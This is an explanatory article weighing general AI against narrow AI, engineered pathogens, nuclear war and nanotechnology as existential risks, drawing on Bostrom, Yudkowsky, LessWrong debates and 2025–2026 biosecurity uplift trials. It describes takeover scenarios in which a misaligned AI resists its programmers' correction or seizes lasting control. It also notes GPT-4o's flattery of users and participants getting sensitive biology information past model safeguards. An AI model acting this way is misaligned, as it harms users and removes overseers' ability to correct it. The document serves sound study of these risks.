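# General AI, narrow AI or other technologies: how to prioritise among existential risks

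## What is being compared, and how the question arose

Prioritising among existential risks means deciding which threats to humanity's long-term survival should get money, researchers and political attention first. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Over the past two decades, a small international network of researchers, donors and charities has made such risks its main work. Much of that network now concentrates on artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that could match or outdo people at nearly all mental work. Some of its members and many outsiders think this focus is mistaken or at least premature. They would start with the narrower AI systems that already exist, or with technologies such as engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, or they would not pick a single target.

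The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about definitions. Two people who mean different things by "existential" or "general" can rank the same dangers in opposite orders.

### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) and reworded the definition a decade later. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole world to almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality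 of life. Existential risks are those where the harm is crushing and reaches almost everyone who would ever live. Probability does not affect this classification, so an existential risk can be very unlikely.

Bostrom counts extinction as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches an advanced level of technology, reaches it in a form that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reaches it without such flaws and then permanently ruins its prospects. This breadth matters when comparing AI with other risks. If machines took over and kept running, intelligent life from Earth would not have ended, on a literal reading of the definition. The takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe under the second half of the definition if the machines had closed off any future worth having. A pandemic or a nuclear war has fewer ways to qualify,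 because it must either kill everybody or do damage from which the survivors' descendants never recover.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, from which recovery is possible. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much such risks differ from existential ones. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills them all. He believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. In a world of about eight billion people, a war that kills 99% would leave some 80 million survivors. If their descendants rebuilt,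 the war would be the worst event in history and a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. Bostrom thinks one might expect rebuilding even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore needs to explain why recovery would fail.

How sharply to separate existential risks from other catastrophes depends on how much one values future generations. For someone who cares mostly about people now alive, the deaths of 99% and of 100% of humanity are almost equally bad. Bostrom cares about the whole future and proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A danger that could kill hundreds of millions, but has hardly any chance of killing everyone, ranks high on the first view and low on the second.

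### Narrow AI, general-purpose models, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system is capable in only one domain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with DNA and other molecules, but it cannot draft a contract or plan a journey. Biosecurity researchers call it a biological design tool, meaning a narrow model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts.

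Companies train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text, code and images. The same model can then write software, summarise case law or help with a physics problem. When a company connects the model to a computer and lets it act over many steps, the industry calls it an agent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

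There is no clean boundary between general and narrow AI, because generality is a matter of degree. It depends on how many domains a system covers, how well it performs in each, and how long it can work without help, and today's models are very uneven on all three. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tested Anthropic's newest public model and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. From a single request, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a working game console, though there were no public instructions for doing so. Mollick also had it choose an open question in his own field, find data and write a paper. The design was clever, and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, and it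 had not preregistered the study as he had asked. When it built a course website based on a poetry syllabus, the first version was accurate but joyless, which the model did not notice. Mollick calls this uneven profile "jagged". The gaps he found were in taste, judgement and knowing when to stop, whereas a few years earlier they would have been plain errors of fact.

### What the leading systems of late 2026 can do

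Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, Fable 5.2 scores 65, Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says its model solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Anthropic also had the model coordinate more than 1,000 agents, which built a prototype operating system in eight days, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product. OpenAI, which rates its models for danger as well as skill, puts Astra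 at "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra is also its first public model to reach "high" for the ability to speed up AI development.

Whether any of these systems counts as AGI depends largely on the definition used. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" when OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* points out that OpenAI itself did not make that claim, and there is no agreed test for it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nevertheless welcomed his audience to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a guess about how people will later look back on the moment, and finds no public evidence of robust human-level ability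 across the full range of real life. Mollick uses a less demanding standard, asking whether a model is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. His answer for Fable 5.2 is "almost". If he is right, a definition that covers nearly all cognitive work, on and off the computer, remains unmet.

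METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October. It concluded that the company was improving its models at close to twice its earlier rate, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the gain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's large caveats: the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and the underlying index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Outsiders cannot verify the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

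### The other technologies

Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that people have altered. People fear that one released by accident or on purpose could spread more widely or kill more often than natural diseases do. Nuclear weapons kill by blast, fire and radiation, and smoke from burning cities might also cool the climate enough to ruin harvests far from the fighting. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building objects atom by atom. People worry that it could lead to mass-produced weapons or devices that copy themselves in the wild, but it does not yet exist in a form that could do either.

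Asteroids and supervolcanoes play little part in the dispute. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thinks they are unlikely to end the species in the next century. There is no comparable record of humanity surviving the new technologies.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare such different dangers usually ask how bad each problem is (scale), how little effort it already gets (neglectedness), and how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability). Spending another million pounds on a huge problem can be a poor use of the money if thousands of well-funded people already work on it, or if nobody knows what to do about it.

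The careers charity 80,000 Hours applies these tests in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* and ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing in the world. It estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important of them, far fewer than work on climate change. This estimate concerns only neglectedness, so someone who accepts it can still doubt that the danger is as large as the charity believes, or that more people working on it would reduce it.

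### The movement and its quarrel

"The movement" is shorthand for three overlapping communities. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or a career can do the most good, and 80,000 Hours is one of their organisations. Existential-risk studies is more academic. Its institutions include Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and, until it closed in 2024, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005. Large donors connect the three communities, among them the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. When one such funder changes its ranking of risks, research groups can gain or lose much of their income.

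The question predates current AI models. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, was devoted entirely to AI when AGI was still remote. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a LessWrong post, objected that the institute had published no quantitative comparison of AI with other dangers. *against "AI risk"* (2012) asked why the institute and the forum worried so much less about biotechnology, nanotechnology and war than about AI.

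There are four positions today. Many in the movement put general AI first. Others would start with narrow AI and the general-purpose models already in use, whose harms are easier to observe and which regulators can already act on. A third camp ranks biotechnology, nuclear weapons or nanotechnology above AI. A fourth would spread effort across many risks, arguing that nobody knows enough to concentrate on one.

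The four camps disagree on five points:

- Whether generality adds a danger of its own, beyond what a collection of capable narrow systems would pose.
- How large each risk is, and whether to count global catastrophes or only existential ones.
- What timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI or another stated level of capability will arrive, do to the ranking. The yearly chance of nuclear war is a state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The first creation of superintelligence carries a step risk, which attaches to passing through a transition once.
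- Whether more effort would reduce each risk, and by how much.
- When a risk merits a dedicated organisation, a body whose stated purpose is to reduce that one risk, and when an institution with a broader remit would handle it better.

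## The case for putting general AI first

People who rank general AI first usually rely on five claims. AGI may come soon. An intelligent adversary would not leave survivors by accident, as a war or a plague might. Companies put vast resources into building AGI, while nobody is known to spend anything comparable on a virus meant to wipe out humanity. An aligned AGI would help with all the other dangers. Few people work on aligning it.

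Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. They might think AGI is a century away but still agree that it would leave no survivors, or expect it next year but doubt that more researchers would help.

### Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known early version of the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He admits that AI is probably the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. Astronomers can use past records to estimate a small yearly probability of an asteroid strike, and physicists can rule out some accidents by calculation, but nobody can do either for AI. Yudkowsky thinks this makes AI more worrying, though one could equally conclude that nobody should be confident about where AI ranks.

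Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is best understood by comparing humans with other animals. Humans had no special advantage in claws or teeth, yet they invented both money and guns. People tend to think of Einstein instead, so they picture a clever machine as a brilliant mathematician in a box, no match for money or a gun. On a scale from an amoeba to a human, he thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny. A machine well above Einstein on that scale might be far better than people at persuasion and long-term strategy as well as mathematics.

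Yudkowsky argues that the range of possible minds is enormous, that few of them would have goals that suit humanity, and that builders will get one of those few only if they know how to aim for it. He does not predict that AIs in general will attack people, and he argues that power alone does not make a machine dangerous. He calls the inference from "it could" to "it would" the fallacy of the giant cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but nobody should expect it to without some reason to think it would want to.

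To show how they could miss, he tells a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about an army that wanted to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of tanks among trees and fifty of empty forest. It then sorted another hundred held-back photographs correctly, but in the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

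Suppose that programmers train an AI to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, and it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough to rearrange matter, it might cover everything in reach with tiny pictures of smiles. The tests would not have revealed this, because the AI's behaviour changes only once it becomes powerful. By then it may also be clever enough to stop its programmers from correcting it.

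Yudkowsky expects the change in power to be sudden, and he explains why by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006. Each generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so 1,200 generations passed in two minutes, and since 1.0006^1200 is roughly 2, the reaction doubled in that time. A few of the neutrons emerge late, and without that delay the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

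For an AI that can improve itself, let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. At *k* = 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all (1/(1 − 0.9994)), and then progress stops. At 1.0006, the chain can continue without limit. Fermi's team added graphite and uranium to their nuclear pile slowly and steadily, but its behaviour changed abruptly when it crossed the equivalent threshold. Yudkowsky concludes that we can learn little from decades of slow AI research about how fast an AI would improve once it could do the research itself. He therefore thinks people must work out how to align AGI before anyone builds it, and should not count on a warning.

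The analogy shows that a threshold is possible, but not that AI has one. Improvements might get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would pull *k* back below 1. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), which set out the Singularity Institute's case, acknowledges this but still argues that progress is likely to be rapid. One reason it gives is that cheap hardware may be plentiful by the time someone writes the crucial software, and whoever owns the software could then run many fast copies at once. The paper is more cautious about when human-level AI will arrive, neither confidently predicting it within a few decades nor ruling it out.

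### Why one small group might matter

A sudden leap would also affect what a small charity could achieve. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky describes a "first-mover effect" that rests on two assumptions. The first AI to cross some key threshold could wipe out humanity if its aims were wrong, and could prevent any later AI from doing so if its aims were right. The future would then depend on one project, and one talented and well-funded group might be enough to make that project go well. Slowing a technology down, he argues, requires the support of a majority of legislators or governments, and giving it up altogether requires everyone's. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he thinks it vastly easier than changing world politics.

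The same assumptions make the task frightening, because somebody has to succeed at the first attempt, before a less careful group finishes. Yudkowsky accepts that the leap may never come. If it doesn't, people could switch to making most AIs safe, and he thinks the earlier preparation would still be useful, since work done for the harder problem would also help with the easier one.

Yudkowsky also asks in which order humanity should face its dangers, a question that Bostrom later developed. He would face AI before nanotechnology, because an aligned superintelligence should help with nanotechnology and with nearly any other problem. Nanotechnology could supply enormously powerful computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to align. If humanity survived nanotechnology first, it would still have to face AI.

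This view reflects pessimism about what ordinary caution can achieve. Humanity has survived the nuclear age so far, but with close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Yudkowsky does not believe that people no wiser than today's could keep surviving such dangers for a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a species needs an average yearly extinction risk below about one in 1.4 million. He doubts that human institutions can be so reliable and sees greater intelligence as the way out, though he also calls creating smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

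*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) adds a reason that does not depend on extinction. A superintelligence would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, so whoever influences those goals at the start may influence the future for a very long time. A pandemic, by contrast, would not control what happens after it. The long-term influence of AI should matter even to altruists who care mainly about preventing suffering, because AI could produce futures with a great deal of it.

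### Disasters and adversaries

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, compares AI with the other candidates and argues that it is hard to kill everyone without trying to. He thinks nuclear war, climate change and even an extremely bad natural pandemic would at most be global catastrophes, rather than cause extinction. Some people live on remote islands, are immune or have stores of food, and nothing would be deliberately trying to kill the survivors.

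An engineered pathogen could be different, because its makers could design it to kill everyone. Soares grants that this might even be easier than building AGI. But he sees no vast resources going into such pathogens, whereas investors put billions of dollars a year into AGI. He thinks a pathogen would end the species only if something very odd happened first, such as a large, competent death cult getting a state's money and keeping its work secret, while AI would do so if people just carried on as they are. He believes that AI companies will by default build a system whose goals they did not intend, and that removing humanity would be a useful step towards almost any such goal.

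The person who had asked Soares for the comparison was not convinced. They argued that an AGI told to run a steelworks at a profit might seize an iron mine, or even enslave a country, but that exterminating its customers seemed to be its most expensive and dangerous option. Some armed forces may also be developing biological weapons in secret, so nobody really knows how much is spent on them. The questioner still thought AGI was the greater hazard, because few powerful organisations want to use a plague while nearly all of them will want AGI, but saw a smaller gap between the two risks than Soares did.

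Another participant replied that a superhuman steelmaker would not need to kill anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. People who remained free might build a rival AI, so the steelmaker would have reason to leave nobody free, and it would then permanently control humanity's future. This is a fair answer under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it replaces the claim that an AGI would kill everyone with the claim that an AGI would take control and keep it. The case for putting AI first needs only the second claim.

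Soares and Yudkowsky have not softened their version of the case. In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought it possible for fallible people to succeed, but the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for careful builders. The encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the book's subtitle as "why superhuman AI would kill us all".

### Five arguments and their answers

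The LessWrong post *Other Existential Risks* (2010) was an early critique of this case. It examines whether a group with the Singularity Institute's resources could do the most good by working on AI. It considers five arguments that it could, labelled A to E, and finds none of them sufficient.

Argument A was that runaway superhuman AI would probably arrive soon. Yudkowsky had put it one to ten decades away, "and probably on the lower side of that". The author agreed that if this was correct, the institute was right to focus on AI, but had seen no detailed reason to believe it. In the comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had co-written the institute's 2010 paper, gave three reasons to take seriously the possibility that such AI would arrive in the coming century. The time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI. Computing hardware was improving predictably,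 which would let researchers run more experiments, encourage them to invent methods that use a lot of computation, and help produce the large datasets that such methods need. Better brain imaging would probably shed light on how human intelligence works. The author promised to think about these reasons.

According to argument B, a friendly AI would greatly reduce every other existential risk. The author agreed that this would be very desirable. But human-level AI might be so distant that humanity would have to survive the other risks without its help.

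Argument C reversed this reasoning. The claim was that if humanity cannot survive in the long run without a friendly AI, it may as well start on one now, because without one it will eventually fail whatever else it does. The author saw some merit in this and respected Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who had defended it. But work on friendly AI takes time away from work on nearer, preventable catastrophes, and the author thought this loss outweighed the benefit.

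Argument D was that risks from advanced technology got less attention than other existential risks, so extra effort on them would achieve more. But it seemed to the author that all existential risks got very little attention. People may also ignore a problem because they know that nothing can be done about it.

The reply, apparently also from Shulman, was that it depends on why a risk gets attention. Governments fund research on countermeasures to disease because ordinary outbreaks kill people, and some of that work would also help against a pathogen that threatened the species. Campaigns against nuclear weapons likewise draw on fear of a nuclear war short of extinction. AI had hardly any smaller disasters to attract similar efforts, although military drones had begun to prompt interest in "machine ethics". Another point in the reply was that people had done very little about AI risk in the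 field's early years, when researchers expected to succeed soon.

Finally, argument E was that dangers such as nuclear war and resource shortages are not existential because they are very unlikely to kill everyone. The author answered that anything that permanently prevents a vastly better future also counts as existential. One commenter then considered disasters that only delay such a future, such as a catastrophe that would set back space colonisation by 10,000 years. Using Bostrom's estimate of the losses from delay, the commenter reckoned that cutting the chance of this catastrophe by 10% would be worth as much as cutting existential risk by 0.0001%. The author accepted the point and said that the worry was about permanent obstacles.

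So much depends on whether a ruined civilisation could rebuild. Some commenters feared it could not, because people have already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores. Others replied that the ruins would be full of refined metal and that no society with even colonial-era technology has ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level. But that historical record is short and does not include a global nuclear war.

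The author recommended gathering more information about all existential risks before favouring one, and concluded that the institute could reasonably claim that AI came first, but not with confidence. In February 2014 the author added a note saying that the institute, by then renamed, had changed substantially and that the criticisms no longer applied to it. The note does not say that anyone had produced the comparison of risks the author had asked for.

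### Wei Dai's challenge and Shulman's reply

Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to LessWrong, raised the matter again two years later in *against "AI risk"*. He asked why the forum and the institute cared so much about an AI that rapidly improves itself and destroys civilisation, and apparently so much less about five other possibilities:

- a disaster involving biotechnology or nanotechnology
- a highly destructive war
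- harmful ideas that spread and override people's values
- a world crowded with "uploads", digital copies of human minds, which compete until they live at bare subsistence
- a single upload that takes control and then settles into a form far short of what a superintelligence could be.

Wei Dai thought it odd to title a series of strategy posts "AI Risk and Opportunity" before any analysis had shown that the risks and opportunities must come from AI. Focusing on one doomsday scenario also made the community look a little like a cult.

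Shulman replied that most of these were already AI risks. An upload is an artificial intelligence by standard definitions, he said, so both upload scenarios count as AI risks. He had put considerable effort into studying the others, and they did not seem to him comparably large and neglected.

He thought biotechnology was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. He thought the risks of catastrophe and extinction from AI were close in size, and both much larger than the risk of extinction through biology. Biological threats also had the attention of governments and Bill Gates, and people would learn from early outbreaks how to prepare for worse ones. Shulman reported that Gates also considered AI the larger existential risk. Gates preferred to work on biology because he saw a larger risk of catastrophe there in the medium term and more that he could do about it, so he and Shulman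 could fund different work without disagreeing about the facts.

Shulman thought nanotechnology was an existential risk mainly if it allowed mass production of weapons that could kill the survivors of an all-out war. He had read several decades of work on the subject and was not impressed by the size of this risk or by the opportunities to reduce it. He noted that others disagreed. Yudkowsky often said he would work on the risk from nanotechnology if AI turned out to be impossible.

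Shulman thought that war without AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology was unlikely to kill everyone. Specialists in nuclear winter had told him that even a global nuclear war was very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe. He also expected a civilisation that had lost its technology to recover it, with help from scrap metal, hydropower, wood and other plant fuels, and surviving books. Another commenter found this too optimistic because running a power grid takes a great deal of skill and wood holds less energy than coal or oil.

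Enormous numbers of people already spend their lives fighting over politics and norms, so Shulman did not think a few more would make much difference to the problem of bad ideas and values. He thought it more promising to influence how and when a decisive technology arrives.

Wei Dai was not satisfied with the point about definitions. Even if "AI risk" covers uploads and slow value drift among humanity's successors, he replied, most people take it to mean a newly built machine that quickly destroys civilisation. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic discusses none of the AI scenarios Dai had listed. He asked whether a newcomer would therefore conclude that the community was focused on a fairly narrow range of futures, and someone, apparently Shulman, answered "Yes."

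How broadly AI is defined affects where it ranks among existential risks. If AI includes every future in which digital minds matter, it is easy to believe that it poses the largest risk, but that belief gives little support to any particular research programme. Research on aligning a single superintelligence, for example, does not necessarily help with a world of competing uploads.

Wei Dai also objected that the phrase "AI risk" understates the problem. It sounds like the risk of an accident in a physics laboratory, so researchers may think their work is harmless as long as it is unlikely to destroy the world this year. He thought that any progress that brings superintelligence nearer without helping to align it does harm, because it leaves less time to work on alignment. Commenters who believed that AI without its own goals would be a safe tool argued with him at length.

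### What has happened to the premises since

The claim that AGI may come soon has strengthened the most. In 2010 its critic saw little reason to believe it, but thought it would settle the matter if true. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick asked whether the newest model matched most experts at intellectual work on a computer, and answered "almost". The remaining gap may take a long time to close, but the objection that AI is too remote to deserve attention is now weak.

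AI has advanced by a different route from the one the institute expected. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, to be solved by new insight rather than more hardware. The systems of 2026 came from large neural networks, huge datasets and a great deal of computation, which is closer to what Shulman described in his comments. This may make safety harder to achieve. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that neural networks are opaque, and he feared that the field would end up with mature, powerful techniques that nobody could use to build a friendly AI. The field now has mature, powerful techniques, but people disagree about whether they can be used to build a friendly AI.

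Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden leap now looks weaker, though nobody has refuted it. AI has spent years better than experts at some tasks and poor at others, which has given the public plenty of notice that more capable systems may follow. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic fits the idea that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show that the process has passed the point where it could sustain itself. In the reactor analogy, researchers still do not know the value of *k*. Without a leap there may be no single first mover, which would remove much of the reason for Yudkowsky's hope that one careful group could settle the matter.

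The race to build more general AI is now plain to see, which strengthens Soares's contrast between AGI and killer viruses. There is still no comparable public effort to make a species-killing pathogen. But the contrast also depends on such a pathogen requiring vast resources, which is now less certain. OpenAI rates its newest model "high" for danger in biology and chemistry, and if AI reduces the resources needed, a small group might do what once took a state. A supporter of putting AI first can count this as another danger from AI. A biosecurity specialist can reasonably answer that the best defence may still be vaccines, clean air and careful laboratories, however the risk is classified.

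AI is also much less neglected than it was. When Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, he found almost no technical literature on making advanced AI safe. There is now a field of research, and developers publish danger ratings for their own models. The few thousand people in the 80,000 Hours estimate are still not many, but the number is no longer close to zero. People who worry about hacking or fraud are also beginning to help indirectly, because they now have their own reasons to want models under control. The 2010 reply on neglect found that this kind of help had barely started. Shulman's comparison with biology dates from 2012, so relying on it today would require a new count of the people and the money.

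Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether one would pursue goals that conflict with human survival, or whether people could stop it if it did. The argument for expecting conflict is coherent and many informed people find it convincing, but it extrapolates from how goals and resources work in general. The claim that an aligned AGI would rescue humanity from its other dangers is also untested. The rescue depends on people solving alignment and on the system's owners then using it for that purpose, and Yudkowsky writes far more about alignment than about the owners in his chapter.

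## The case for starting with narrow and present-day AI

Two different groups want to shift some attention from AGI to the AI that people already use. Some fear a catastrophe and think a narrow system could cause one. Others are concerned with discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and the power of a few companies, and they think talk of catastrophe draws money and political effort away from these problems. Their remedies differ too. A biosecurity specialist might want tighter control of models that design proteins without objecting to research on superintelligence, while a campaigner against biased welfare algorithms might think both subjects already get too much money.

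### Danger in a single domain

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a model with powerful biological capabilities would be enough for an expert who wants to make a biological weapon, even if the model couldn't do unrelated tasks such as drafting contracts. The article makes the same point about large-scale cyberattacks and about amateurs who want to build a radioactive "dirty bomb".

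The article also predicts that such dangers will come before AGI, because AI has improved unevenly. AGI requires competence at nearly everything, including the skills that improve slowest, while a catastrophe might require only one of the skills that improve fastest.

Another argument is tactical. People disagree about what AGI means and many doubt that it is near, so they can easily dismiss a warning that depends on it. A warning about a model that could help design a pathogen avoids this problem. But Transformer does not recommend ignoring AGI, and concedes that loss of control depends on AGI.

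Part of the prediction already looks right, since OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's danger as high in cybersecurity and biology while people still dispute whether any model counts as AGI. But no catastrophe has followed, and Astra is a general-purpose model that is very strong in some dangerous fields, not a narrow system. One of the article's own examples, GPT-4o, is also general-purpose. It is an older OpenAI model whose flattery of its users may have played a part in several suicides. The argument works better as a claim about any model that becomes dangerous in one field before it is good at everything, whether or not its makers built it for a single purpose.

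That difference in purpose still affects what regulators should try to control. Biology is where researchers have studied it most closely.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models learn from text, so they mainly make existing knowledge easier to use. They can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed. Sandbrink suggests this was partly because its chief biologist misunderstood some basic points and could not get a published procedure to work. An AI assistant might have helped with both problems.

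Biological design tools learn from biological data and mostly help people who are already skilled. Sandbrink worries that they could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst harm that anyone could cause. Some biologists think that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade deadliness against ease of spread. A designer would not have to accept this trade-off, so a good enough tool might help produce a pathogen worse than any that has evolved naturally, perhaps bad enough to pose an existential threat. Better tools could also make biological weapons more attractive to states, which have found them too unpredictable to have much military use.

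Sandbrink called bioterrorism with designed pathogens a low-probability scenario, because few people want to carry it out and the design would still take skill, time and money. He described most of the risks in the article as speculative. He was most concerned about the combination of design tools that increase the maximum possible harm and language models that then let many more people cause harm on that scale.

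How much chatbots can help with laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the part of the work that nobody writes down. Some of it is physical, such as the feel of handling a pipette, and Sandbrink expected chatbots to make little difference there. A chatbot might supply another part, the small adjustments that an experienced colleague could explain if asked.

### A laboratory trial with novices

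*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help beginners with real laboratory work. The 153 participants were recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

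For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked through five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a laboratory stand-in instead of a dangerous pathogen. They received safety training, but nobody taught them techniques or told them which materials to choose. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

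The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

There were some signs of a benefit elsewhere. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with chatbots came to think less of them as the weeks passed,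 and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, so real work would be harder. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and their successors are stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

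Mid-2025 chatbots did not give beginners the skills of virologists, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its results cannot establish how much the models of late 2026 would help.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks, which involve no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.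 However, the study was small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice work, and a few participants found some of the public questions online.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review both studies and conclude that AI currently helps far more with digital than physical work. They caution against comparing the figures directly, because the tasks were so different. They also think that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If so, trials of beginners test the wrong group. The physical barrier may also be shrinking. In one set of experiments they describe, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by a language model.

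### What the design tools can do so far

In the most striking result with design tools, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to generate complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting phages were viable. Most earlier design work had produced single proteins or small groups of genes. But according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments confirming that it works.

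There is a considerable gap between the phage designs and a pathogen capable of causing a disaster. The phage designs began from a small and well-understood virus, and other researchers found that Evo 2 yields viable genomes only within a narrow range of known sequences. A disaster-causing pathogen would have to reproduce in people, spread between them, make them seriously ill and get past their immune defences, so a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

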